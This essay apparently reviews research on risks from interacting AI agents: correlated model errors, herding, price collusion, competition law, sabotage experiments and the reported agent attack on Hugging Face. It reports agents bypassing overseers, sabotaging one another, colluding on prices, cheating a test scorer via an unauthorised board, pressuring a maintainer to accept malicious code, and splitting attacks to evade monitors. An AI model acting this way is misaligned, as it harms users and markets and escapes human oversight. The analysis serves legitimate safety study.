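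The model makes the strong assumptions that the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, and receive the same actual payoff. It also assumes that each agent knows the other disagrees with it about both campaigns, yet neither revises its estimate. Real agents might resolve their disagreement by talking, though Agrawal and colleagues accept that communication could help or make things worse. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already shown that designers can induce corrigibility in particular games by choosing what the agents believe. So the result from Agrawal and colleagues shows only that a group of corrigible agents is not guaranteed to be corrigible. It does not show how often such groups fail.

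The formal model does not cover agents with different developers and different principals. Agrawal and colleagues expect this case to be harder but do not prove it. In an earlier version of the paper, they illustrate it with two countries whose cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. Each country gets 6 if both agents wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is stable, but so is both acting, because an agent that expects the other to act does better by acting too. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if any stable outcome has an agent bypassing its overseer, so this pair counts as incorrigible even though a better outcome is available. A trustworthy signal between the two countries might be enough for both agents to wait.

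Experiments with language models support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Shen and colleagues found that teams of agents did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. They took ten of their 12 tasks from cases in which American federal agencies had punished companies. One task asked for a plan to raise a regional bank's market share and profit, a problem that a real lender had addressed through discrimination. With Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, the teams' proposals scored 2.9 points lower than single agents' on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.3 points lower excluding refusals. A language model gave these scores, but human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also scored the teams' lower.

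The transcripts suggest why. A manager agent divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents raised concerns by email, but other agents ignored the messages and then stopped writing to them. In a software task, one agent proposed recommending as much misinformation as possible because it attracted more views. A second agent approved this, although it had written a more balanced method. A model's behavior when it sees the whole problem may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave when it sees only a part.

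With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy tasks and in a task about treating patients for sepsis, but it stayed the same size in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, although one of them scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. Better training of single agents thus sometimes carries over to the group, but developers would have to test each kind of group to find out whether it had.

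Hammond and colleagues simulated a simpler case, in which one driving agent trained on American conventions and another trained on Indian conventions usually failed to make way for an ambulance. One model described a scene on a two-lane road in words, and the two agents each chose a move, such as changing to the right lane. A failure meant that their moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance, not that there was a crash. They were compared with an untrained pair, so some of the failures may have come from the extra training itself. A pair trained on the same convention would have been a better comparison. The experiment still illustrates a gap in a safety case that assumes "other drivers follow the rules", since that would be true of both agents even though their rules differ.

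None of these studies combined models from different developers. Both drivers ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and each of Shen and colleagues' teams used a single model. Mixing models could make matters worse, because they may follow different conventions, but it could also help. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a supervising agent built on the same kind of model as the agents it watches may share their biases. A supervisor built on another developer's model might catch problems that this one would miss.

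### What developers test now

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card reporting the tests it ran. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found in August 2026 that these cards contained almost nothing about groups of agents. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what several agents can do together. The only other example he names is Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition between agents. He does not say whether the competitors run on different developers' models, so his account does not show whether any developer tests its model against a rival's. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on these risks and has an interest in finding gaps, but his claim would be easy to refute if a developer had published more.

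Testing what a group of agents can do would do little to check developer A's assumption. Such a test measures how much several copies can achieve together, but A needs to know how other developers' agents will treat its own. A competition would come closer, though it covers only the models that took part, with the instructions they had at the time.

Monitoring has a similar limit. As far as Anderson knows, every current monitoring scheme examines the record of one agent at a time. In 2025 a hacking group evaded Anthropic's safeguards by dividing an attack into tasks that looked harmless and giving them to separate Claude agents. If A's case relied on a monitor to catch dishonest trades, it would also have to assume that nobody spreads a dishonest trade over several agents, some of which A may not run. Bisconti and colleagues argue that safety measures in general, including filters and safety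 training, rest on the assumption that one model is answering one user. Their paper reports no experiments, but it proposes measurements such as how long an error takes to reach half the agents in a network.

There is less to report on companies' frameworks for assessing dangerous models. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 recognises that a model may behave well in most settings and badly in some, but Anderson thinks it underestimates the chance that many agents will go wrong at the same time. A safety case might rest on evidence that a model has no hidden goal that it pursues everywhere. That evidence would not rule out something in a shared codebase or on a popular website making many agents misbehave at once. Anderson thinks messages between OpenAI's agents may have had this effect during the attack on Hugging Face.

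### The comparison with aircraft, medicines and power plants

People who regard the risk as ordinary can reply that engineers never test every combination. Standards limit how much electrical interference each piece of aircraft equipment may give off and set how much it must withstand, so an engine can work alongside a radio it was never tested with. Drug companies find out which enzymes break down a new medicine, then test it with a few drugs that strongly affect those enzymes rather than with every other medicine. A power plant must keep running through dips in voltage and frequency of a stated size, whichever other plant caused them.

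These industries also design for the worst case. A twin-engined airliner must be able to continue its take-off if one engine fails, so its safety does not depend on knowing why engines fail. When something goes wrong, investigators and regulators look for the cause, and makers change the product or warn its users. On this view, A's assumption about sellers' agents is normal. The platform should set standards for how agents trade, A should design its agent to withstand the worst seller the standards permit, and everyone should learn from the accidents.

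The comparison is good, but it works best for parts that do not adapt to each other. A radio does not start emitting more interference because the engine can tolerate slightly more than the standard allows. Two medicines can change each other's effects, but neither adapts to gain an advantage over the other. Where adaptation occurs, a single approval is not enough. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a trial that was accurate when regulators approved a drug may no longer be accurate twenty years later. Hospitals therefore track resistance and restrict some drugs.

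Power plants are the closest match. Each adjusts its output in response to grid conditions, which the other plants also affect, and controllers that are stable on their own can produce growing swings when they are connected. Engineers can manage this because the grid operator commonly requires plant owners to hand over mathematical models of their controllers, studies how a new plant will behave with the existing ones, and can refuse or delay the connection. Developer A has neither a description of the other developers' agents nor the power to keep them out. Also, no developer can describe a language model as exactly as a plant controller, which follows rules that its designers wrote down.

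Standards for agents' messages are also difficult because agents deal with each other in ordinary language. A standard can require every quote to state a price, a quantity and a date, but it cannot easily require an agent's reasons to be good ones. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents arranged a meeting for their principals. The researchers replaced one honest agent with one that always answered promptly but kept making excuses for why its principal could not attend. The group often postponed the meeting beyond the requested week. Engineers who design computer networks usually check them against a fixed list of faults, such as a machine that does not answer or one that tells different machines different things, but the stalling agent had neither of these faults.

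An incomplete instruction caused the delay in that experiment. Nobody had told the agents how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting, and a rule on those points might have prevented the delay. This partly supports the optimists, because engineers can add a rule after each such failure. The platform could also ban free text and accept only filled-in forms. Both measures work better for buying tins than for negotiating a contract whose terms nobody knows in advance.

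### Whether an agent can be safe against any counterpart

The most ambitious kind of worst-case design would make A's agent safe whatever the sellers' agents did, so A could drop the assumption about them from its safety case. Hammond and colleagues note that this kind of guarantee is possible in games where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, because a player can choose a strategy that secures a minimum result against any opponent. In trade, both sides can gain, and how well one side does usually depends on whether the other cooperates. A purchasing agent can guarantee that no seller will cheat it by never buying anything, but then the shelves it is meant to stock would be empty.

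More useful guarantees are possible if the claim covers only what the agent itself can do. Suppose the platform's payment system rejects any order that would take the day's total above £20,000 and any order to a seller the retailer has not approved. These limits hold even if a seller's agent completely deceives the purchasing agent, because they do not depend on the model. Großmann, who is otherwise sceptical of safety guarantees, accepts that narrow goals such as restricting an agent to approved actions can be achieved under restricted conditions. A could then claim that, whatever sellers' agents do, the retailer cannot lose more than £20,000 a day through the platform. This modest claim would be valuable to a retailer, and A could support it without knowing anything about rival models.

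The honesty part of A's original claim is harder to defend because it depends on how the model responds to any message a seller's agent might send, and the possible messages are unlimited. Großmann cites a proof that no finite set of observations can in general certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. The proof concerns the worst case, so A may still collect good evidence that its agent is usually honest, but that evidence cannot guarantee honesty with every counterpart.

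Training an agent to withstand bad counterparts can also make it treat others worse. Anderson reports that Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with some business-specific training, and it disappeared in a later model trained without either. The businesses were only simulated, but if A hardened its purchasing agent in this way, it might strengthen its own safety case while making B's and C's assumptions about that agent false.

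Agents that each stay within their limits can also cause harm together. Suppose 40 retailers each use a purchasing agent that may cancel up to ten standing orders a day. Suppliers could lose 400 orders in one morning without any agent exceeding its limit. A's safety case could be correct and still not cover this, because A does not know how many other agents will cancel or why. The platform, which sees the total, could write a safety case for the whole market, using the developers' cases as part of its evidence. Behavioural contracts between agents or joint audits might support the assumptions that no single developer can check.

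## Herding and price collusion among agents that follow instructions

Economists call it herding when many people or firms take the same action at about the same time, as the 40 retailers' agents did. They also have a long-established theory of how rival sellers can keep prices high without discussing them. Both patterns can arise among agents that obey their principals, so if any part of the risk from interacting agents is ordinary systemic risk, these two should be.

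### Why agents act alike

Copies of one model have the same learned habits, so they tend to make the same mistakes unless their instructions or past records lead them to act differently. Agents on different models can also make the same mistake if they share data. For example, two of them will both order too much if they rely on a sales forecast inflated by a misplaced decimal point.

Agents may also have only a trigger in common, meaning an event that reaches all of them at once, such as the port authority's warning. A trigger can lead to harm even if no agent makes a mistake, as when all the purchasing agents cancelled to protect their own retailers.

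Agents can also copy one another. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that language-model agents revise their choices when they are unsure and their peers seem very confident. Automated traders reacting to one another had a similar effect in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, long before language-model agents existed.

### A hundred agents that each fail one time in a hundred

Suppose 100 purchasing agents each misread one warning in a hundred. On average, one agent fails per warning, whatever models the agents use. But the models do affect how often many agents fail together.

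| Arrangement | At least 10 fail | At least 40 fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents fail independently | About 1 in 13 million | Practically never | Practically never |
| Five independent developers, 20 agents each | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One model and one trigger | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the agents behave as a single agent, so either all fail or none do. In the middle row, each developer's 20 agents fail as a block. The chance that all five blocks work is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 95.1 per cent, which leaves a 4.9 per cent chance that at least one fails. The chance that all five fail is 0.01<sup>5</sup>.

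Using several developers therefore makes the worst case much rarer but medium-sized failures more common. If the food supply can cope with 20 confused agents but not with 40, moving from one developer to five cuts the chance of a crisis from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If 20 confused agents are already too many, the same move raises the chance from 1 per cent to 4.9 per cent. Before telling retailers to spread their agents over more developers, a regulator would need to know how many confused agents the food supply can cope with.

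The middle row also assumes that one developer's model is no more likely to fail because another's has failed. Current evidence contradicts this.

### Whether different developers' models fail separately

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points to this agreement after allowing for the models' accuracy, and 7 points on a second set. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them.

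Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the models always fail together, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be. Across six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Adjusting for each question's difficulty, measured by how weaker models performed on it, barely changed the result.

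The developer's name is therefore a poor guide to diversity. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors came from different families, though the experiment compared only a few models. Hossain and colleagues found much more independence between leading models and small, freely downloadable ones, with an error correlation of only 0.07. But a retailer that adds a weaker model for diversity also adds that model's extra mistakes.

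Taking a vote among several models may not help much either. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Some of these figures exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two models that always answered "about 50 per cent" would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar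 designs make the models resemble each other, but does not separate these causes.

Using different models is still better than using copies of one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Spreading agents over several developers would therefore reduce the worst-case risk, but by much less than the table suggests.

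The size of the reduction depends on what causes the shared errors, because a correlation describes only pairs of models. Suppose the five developers' models have a correlation of 0.56. In an unfavourable case, a common cause decides the result for all five models 56 per cent of the time, and their results are independent the rest of the time. All 100 agents then fail together on about one warning in 180, instead of one in ten billion. Even a correlation of 0.05 would raise the chance to about one in 2,000. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows whether rare misreadings of port warnings are as correlated as mistakes in judging text.

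Most of this evidence comes from models answering questions, but Kim and colleagues simulated a job market. Each firm picked a model at random from a set of 20 and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if each firm had ranked applicants at random. Part of the difference is legitimate, since competent recruiters should agree that some applicants are unsuitable.

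The closest evidence on agents doing a whole task comes from software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents built on models from several companies write the same missile-interception program. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the written specification, which every agent received. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

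Ron and colleagues were repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 human programmers also made many of the same mistakes, so correlated errors are not unique to AI. Clearer instructions can remove some of these errors, whichever models the agents use. A port authority could do more for the food supply by rewriting an ambiguous warning than by telling retailers which developers to buy from.

### Conformity among copies of one model

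Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026, shows how similarly agents can behave when they also share a model and a starting point. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents had to build a computer game together. They all came online at once, and 18 of them each created a separate working copy of the code under the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another group, told to create something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, all the agents settled on one strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

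Conflict over a shared resource is harder to fix than a duplicate name, which can be made unique by, for example, adding a random number. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system that could handle limited traffic. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Because the programs repeated their requests, we can't calculate from these numbers what share of the jobs failed.

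The flood may have been due more to competition for slots than to conformity. Once some agents ask 30 times a second, an agent that asks once a minute will rarely get a slot, so agents from five different developers might well all end up sending rapid requests. Limiting each agent to one request a second would have prevented the flood without changing the models.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. The evidence that different developers' models share errors makes this plausible, but Anthropic did not test a mixture of developers' models, so its experiments don't show how much variety a mixture would add.

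Platforms can also reduce herding by delaying information about what other agents have done. Lee and colleagues suggest that a prediction market, where agents bet on future events, could delay publishing their combined bets so that early ones do not sway the rest. A food platform could hide other retailers' cancellations for an hour. This would reduce copying but not herding caused by a shared trigger, since every agent would still read the port warning at the same moment.

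### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

The four suppliers in the wholesale market all want a high price, but each also wants to undercut the others. Economists study this as a repeated game, in which the same sellers set prices again and again.

Suppose n suppliers sell identical tins and have the same unit cost, and buyers always choose the cheapest. If every supplier charges the price a monopolist would choose, they share the monopoly profit, Π, and each earns Π/n per period. A supplier that cuts its price by a penny takes the whole market and earns almost Π until its rivals notice. The rivals then permanently lower their prices to cost, and nobody makes any profit.

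Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of £1 earned in the next period. Keeping the high price for ever is worth Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals Π/(n(1 − δ)). Cutting the price is worth Π. No supplier gains from a cut if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which is true when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The discount factor must be at least 2/3 for three suppliers, 3/4 for the four in the wholesale market, and 7/8 for eight. A high price is harder to sustain with more suppliers, because each gives up a larger share of the market by not undercutting.

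Fast price matching makes the condition much easier to meet. A "period" here is the time rivals take to respond, and the shorter it is, the less suppliers discount the next period's profits. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, suppliers that took a year to respond would have a discount factor of about 0.91, enough to sustain a high price among 11 of them. If they responded within a day, it would be about 0.9997, enough for more than 3,800. If agents matched every cut before a buyer could place an order, the supplier that cut its price would win no extra customers.

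A cartel of 3,800 sellers is absurd, which suggests that impatience rarely stops real cartels. More often, sellers cannot agree on a price, cannot see a rival's secret discount, or cannot keep new competitors out. Pricing agents might overcome the first two obstacles by constantly reading posted prices, but they can do less about the third. The condition also shows only that a high price can last. A competitive price can last in the same game, so experiments are needed to find out which one agents reach.

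### Pricing experiments with language models

Economists had already seen simple learning programs reach high prices in simulations. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) says they claim to be the first to do so. They told pairs of agents running on GPT-4, now an old model, to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had mentioned coordination. Later experiments have varied the number of sellers, the information they have and the models they use.

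Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a similar market. Each paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but equal prices alone do not prove it, because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when they compete fiercely. Matched prices well above cost would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic does not report how far above cost they were.

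Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured prices against a competitive benchmark in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mostly with agents running on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Two patient agents charged 22 per cent more than the benchmark. The gap fell to 10 per cent when one agent had instructions to care only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when only one agent could see its rival's past prices. Both results fit the theory of collusion, since an impatient seller is more tempted to undercut and a seller that cannot see a price cut cannot respond to it.

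The number of sellers also mattered, but the effect was not linear. Prices were 36 per cent above the benchmark with three patient agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. All had a discount factor of 0.95, which would be enough to sustain collusion among 20 sellers in the simpler game above. The larger groups seem to have failed to settle on a price, which is consistent with the view that impatience is not the main obstacle to collusion.

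Pairing a larger model with a smaller one from the same family barely reduced collusion, because the larger one set a price and the smaller one learned to follow it. The best evidence for markets with several developers is an experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, by the economist Jun Yeong Lee (2026). Lee used four cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek as sellers in a four-firm market. The models could not communicate, and each saw only the last 20 periods and its own short notes. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

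Lee's collusion index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

| Models used by the four sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
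| Two Gemini and two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The all-GPT market has a low index because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that buyers left, which hurt both customers and sellers.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The index averaged 0.31 across all mixtures, including three with GPT that the table leaves out, and 0.40 across single-model markets. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. A mixture of Gemini and Claude had the highest index of any market. An earlier experiment, which Lee summarises, found that pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

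Only the market with one model from each developer was clearly less collusive than the single-model markets. The cause may be diversity, or it may be the GPT model, which never stopped changing its prices. Most markets that contained it failed to settle. Lee did not run a market with three developers and no GPT model, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Each market was run only 20 times, so the evidence for most individual mixtures is also weak. More capable models given time to reason might behave differently.

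Lee's data also suggest that these agents may not have been colluding in the way the theory describes. Every Gemini agent started at a price of 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents responded with a price cut only 22 per cent of the time and Claude agents only 18 per cent. In the repeated game, fear of punishment keeps prices high, but prices in Lee's markets seem to have stayed high largely because the agents stopped competing.

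If rivals rarely respond to a price cut, an agent that served its supplier well would often undercut them. Lee calculates that a seller that charges 1.50 while its three rivals stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. In mixed markets, DeepSeek agents priced a few cents below Gemini agents and earned more. High prices may therefore partly reflect poor bargaining. If so, better models could bring them down. But better models could also learn to punish price cuts reliably, which would keep prices high. Experiments with cheap models cannot settle which effect would be stronger.

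No public data yet show how language-model agents affect prices in real markets, because firms have only recently begun to use them. Lee cites a study of older pricing software at German petrol stations. It found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

### What competition law can reach

Under competition law, collusion usually requires an agreement. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The EU's equivalent also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination that still requires some contact between firms. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and charge the same high price normally break neither law.

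One practical reason for this limit is that, although a court can order managers to stop meeting in hotel rooms, it cannot sensibly order a shop to ignore its rival's prices. Firms in a competitive market also respond to each other's prices, so a ban on doing so could punish the behaviour that keeps prices low.

Existing law fits one of Anthropic's two pricing games better than the other. In the first, agents agree on minimum prices through a private channel, as human cartels do, and their messages would be evidence of the agreement. A court would still have to decide whether the agreement binds a supplier that knew nothing about it, but firms are already liable when employees fix prices without permission. In the second, agents match prices on a public board and make no agreement that a court could easily identify.

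Agents leave records that human sellers usually avoid making. In Lee's experiment, about half of the notes by Gemini and Claude agents mentioned cooperation or coordination, and more than a fifth used some form of the word "collude". Similar notes by a sales manager would interest an investigator. They might be evidence that a seller expected its rivals to keep prices high, but not that the rivals had agreed to do so. An agent's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its price, and a word count does not distinguish "we should collude" from "avoid collusion".

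Recent cases and laws have mostly dealt with shared data and shared software. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues describe the case as targeting information sharing between competitors. Their experiment supports that approach, since prices fell when one of the two agents could no longer see its rival's past prices. Restricting information sharing would do less in the wholesale market, where the platform posts every price publicly.

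California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software that several firms use and that draws on competitors' data. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent action. But the law's main bans still apply only if firms agree or conspire, or if someone coerces a firm into adopting a recommended price. Three suppliers that each chose developer B's model for their own reasons might have done neither. If they had chosen models from three developers, it would be harder still to say that they used common software.

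Deciding whom to hold responsible is also hard. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to raise the price, but other sellers' agents often earned more from the increase. Liability based on who raised the price would fall on the supplier that gained least among those that colluded, while liability based on who gained most would fall on a supplier whose agent had only followed.

### Whether this is a gap in the law or something new

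Even when people set prices, economists and judges knew that tacit price matching could escape competition law. Agents may widen this gap because they can watch prices constantly and respond at once. They may also produce high prices without any supplier having thought of it, so there may be no guilty manager to find. Besides hiding live prices from sellers, the platform could let buyers make sealed requests for quotes. A competition authority could monitor profit margins and block mergers that leave too few sellers.

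The best evidence that the risk is new is that prices depend on which models share a market. Markets with both Gemini and Claude were more collusive than markets with either alone, so neither Google nor Anthropic could have learned this by testing its own model against copies of itself. Darius and colleagues call behaviour emergent when it arises from interaction and nobody can deduce it from the parts separately. This result nearly fits that definition, although testing the models together easily reveals it. It supports the claim that developers' separate safety cases are not enough. It gives less support to the claim that the remedy must come from alignment research, because a platform that tracks prices can detect the harm without understanding any of the models.

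Herding among copies of one model is less novel than that. A developer that shows one copy the port warning has a good idea of what thousands of copies will do, although it may not know how many are in use or what else they have read. Financial supervisors already worry about many firms relying on the same few suppliers. The finding that models from different developers share so many errors is more worrying, because it weakens the usual remedy of using several suppliers. It is a reason to limit how fast orders can change and to keep larger warehouse stocks, measures that work even when every agent makes the same mistake.

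Price collusion would become an alignment problem in the ordinary sense if suppliers sincerely told their agents to compete and the agents colluded anyway. The evidence on this conflicts. When Keppo and colleagues told agents on GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to avoid collusion, two patient agents' prices fell from 57 per cent above the competitive benchmark to 29 per cent below it. In the earlier experiment with pairs of different developers' models, Lee reports that a written ban did not reduce collusion. The two experiments used different markets and models, so it is unclear which result is typical. A supplier that profits from high prices has little reason to give the instruction, and an outsider may be unable to check whether it has.

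## Sabotage, unsanctioned cooperation and the spread of misbehaviour between agents

The suppliers in the pricing experiments would have welcomed their agents' behaviour. Pessimists have a stronger case when agents do things their principals would forbid, such as sabotaging one another's work or joining an attack on another company. These are alignment failures by the cause test, so the dispute is whether contact between agents makes them a different kind of problem.

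### Three agents with incompatible orders

After seeing similar behaviour in real use, Anthropic deliberately set up a conflict. It gave three agents access to the same Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. In each run, all three agents used the same Claude model and started with no information about each other. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

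With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They locked each other's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised harmful code as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent shut the others out by force, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce, when all the agents agreed on a way to stop. In a truce, the agents often removed their harmful code, apologised and asked for a human to step in.

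In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fight ended by force or was never settled, whereas 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic does not conclude that newer models are outgrowing the fault, as an optimist might, because its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. It argues that more capable models are not necessarily more willing to cooperate, and that they can take forceful action sooner.

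Another Anthropic experiment supports this view. Groups of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game from shared code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, regularly worked on other agents' files and still got most of its changes into the finished program.

The improvement in the sabotage experiment is large, but it comes from a few models by one developer. Those models may differ in training methods as well as capability, so the experiment cannot show which of the two produced the truces. The agents in each run were also copies of one model, which probably helped them agree on what counted as a fair settlement. Every agent had to consent to a truce, so a single agent running another developer's model could have prevented it.

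A truce can also leave a user worse off. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest between their versions of the program and keep the best one. The agent working in the programming language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up the job their users had assigned them. If those users had been rival companies, two of them would have lost a contest they never agreed to enter.

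Ordinary engineering could have prevented much of the damage. One agent noted that it had full administrative control of the shared machine. A sensible company would not give that much control to three contractors with conflicting instructions. Restricting access works only where someone controls the shared resource, so it may fail on the open web.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to attack the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents ran on several models, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), but OpenAI had built them all. OpenAI published its own investigation in August. On the same day, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*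 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), whose investigators had worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

Greenblatt's summary of the findings says that about 1,200 agents taking a test of hacking skill in separate environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to get its automatic scorer to accept the cheats. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account.

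Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It is unclear how much alignment training the models had received. The incident shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale without permission, but because the test conditions were unusual, it is poor evidence of how often released products would do so.

Investigators have not settled why so many agents joined. Anderson suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which would have made them more receptive to what they read there. OpenAI partly blames training its agents to work under a coordinating agent, which may have taught them to defer to other agents. If OpenAI is right, other developers' agents may have learned the same habit, since Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its agents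 in a similar way.

Ideas also spread from one test to another through the board. *Interactive Alignment* (2026), a paper that treats the incident as a case of cultural evolution, describes how later agents accepted the account of events that earlier agents had left behind. One of the later agents reasoned that it should recruit more agents and assign them tasks. But a passage quoted on the forum page of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* describes an agent that judged another agent's uploads to be malicious and decided not to take part.

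The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were fake, so even complete transcripts might mislead investigators.

It is also uncertain how much cooperation adds to what agents can do. Anthropic tested this by giving 45 agents a shared forum and asking them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents were told to search. Within those parts, the group and the separate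 agents found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of text processed.

So most of the gap came from more effort and a freer choice of where to look. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anderson expects cooperation to matter more in real attacks, because many agents can act before the defenders respond. He also reports that OpenAI's agents used techniques that others had posted on the board, and that the agents might have failed without them.

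### The British government's findings

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned coordination involving another developer's agents. According to Anderson, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated with other agents across separate test runs through public code repositories, and used accounts that other agents had created. During the tests, Mythos 5 also pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

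Any company's agents can read a public repository, so agents of different developers could meet and cooperate there. There is no sign that they did. Anderson describes the incident as coordination among Anthropic agents and mentions no other developer's model. As more agents use such sites, it may become harder to tell whether different developers' agents are cooperating, because a message doesn't necessarily show which developer's model wrote it.

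### How one agent's output changes another's conduct

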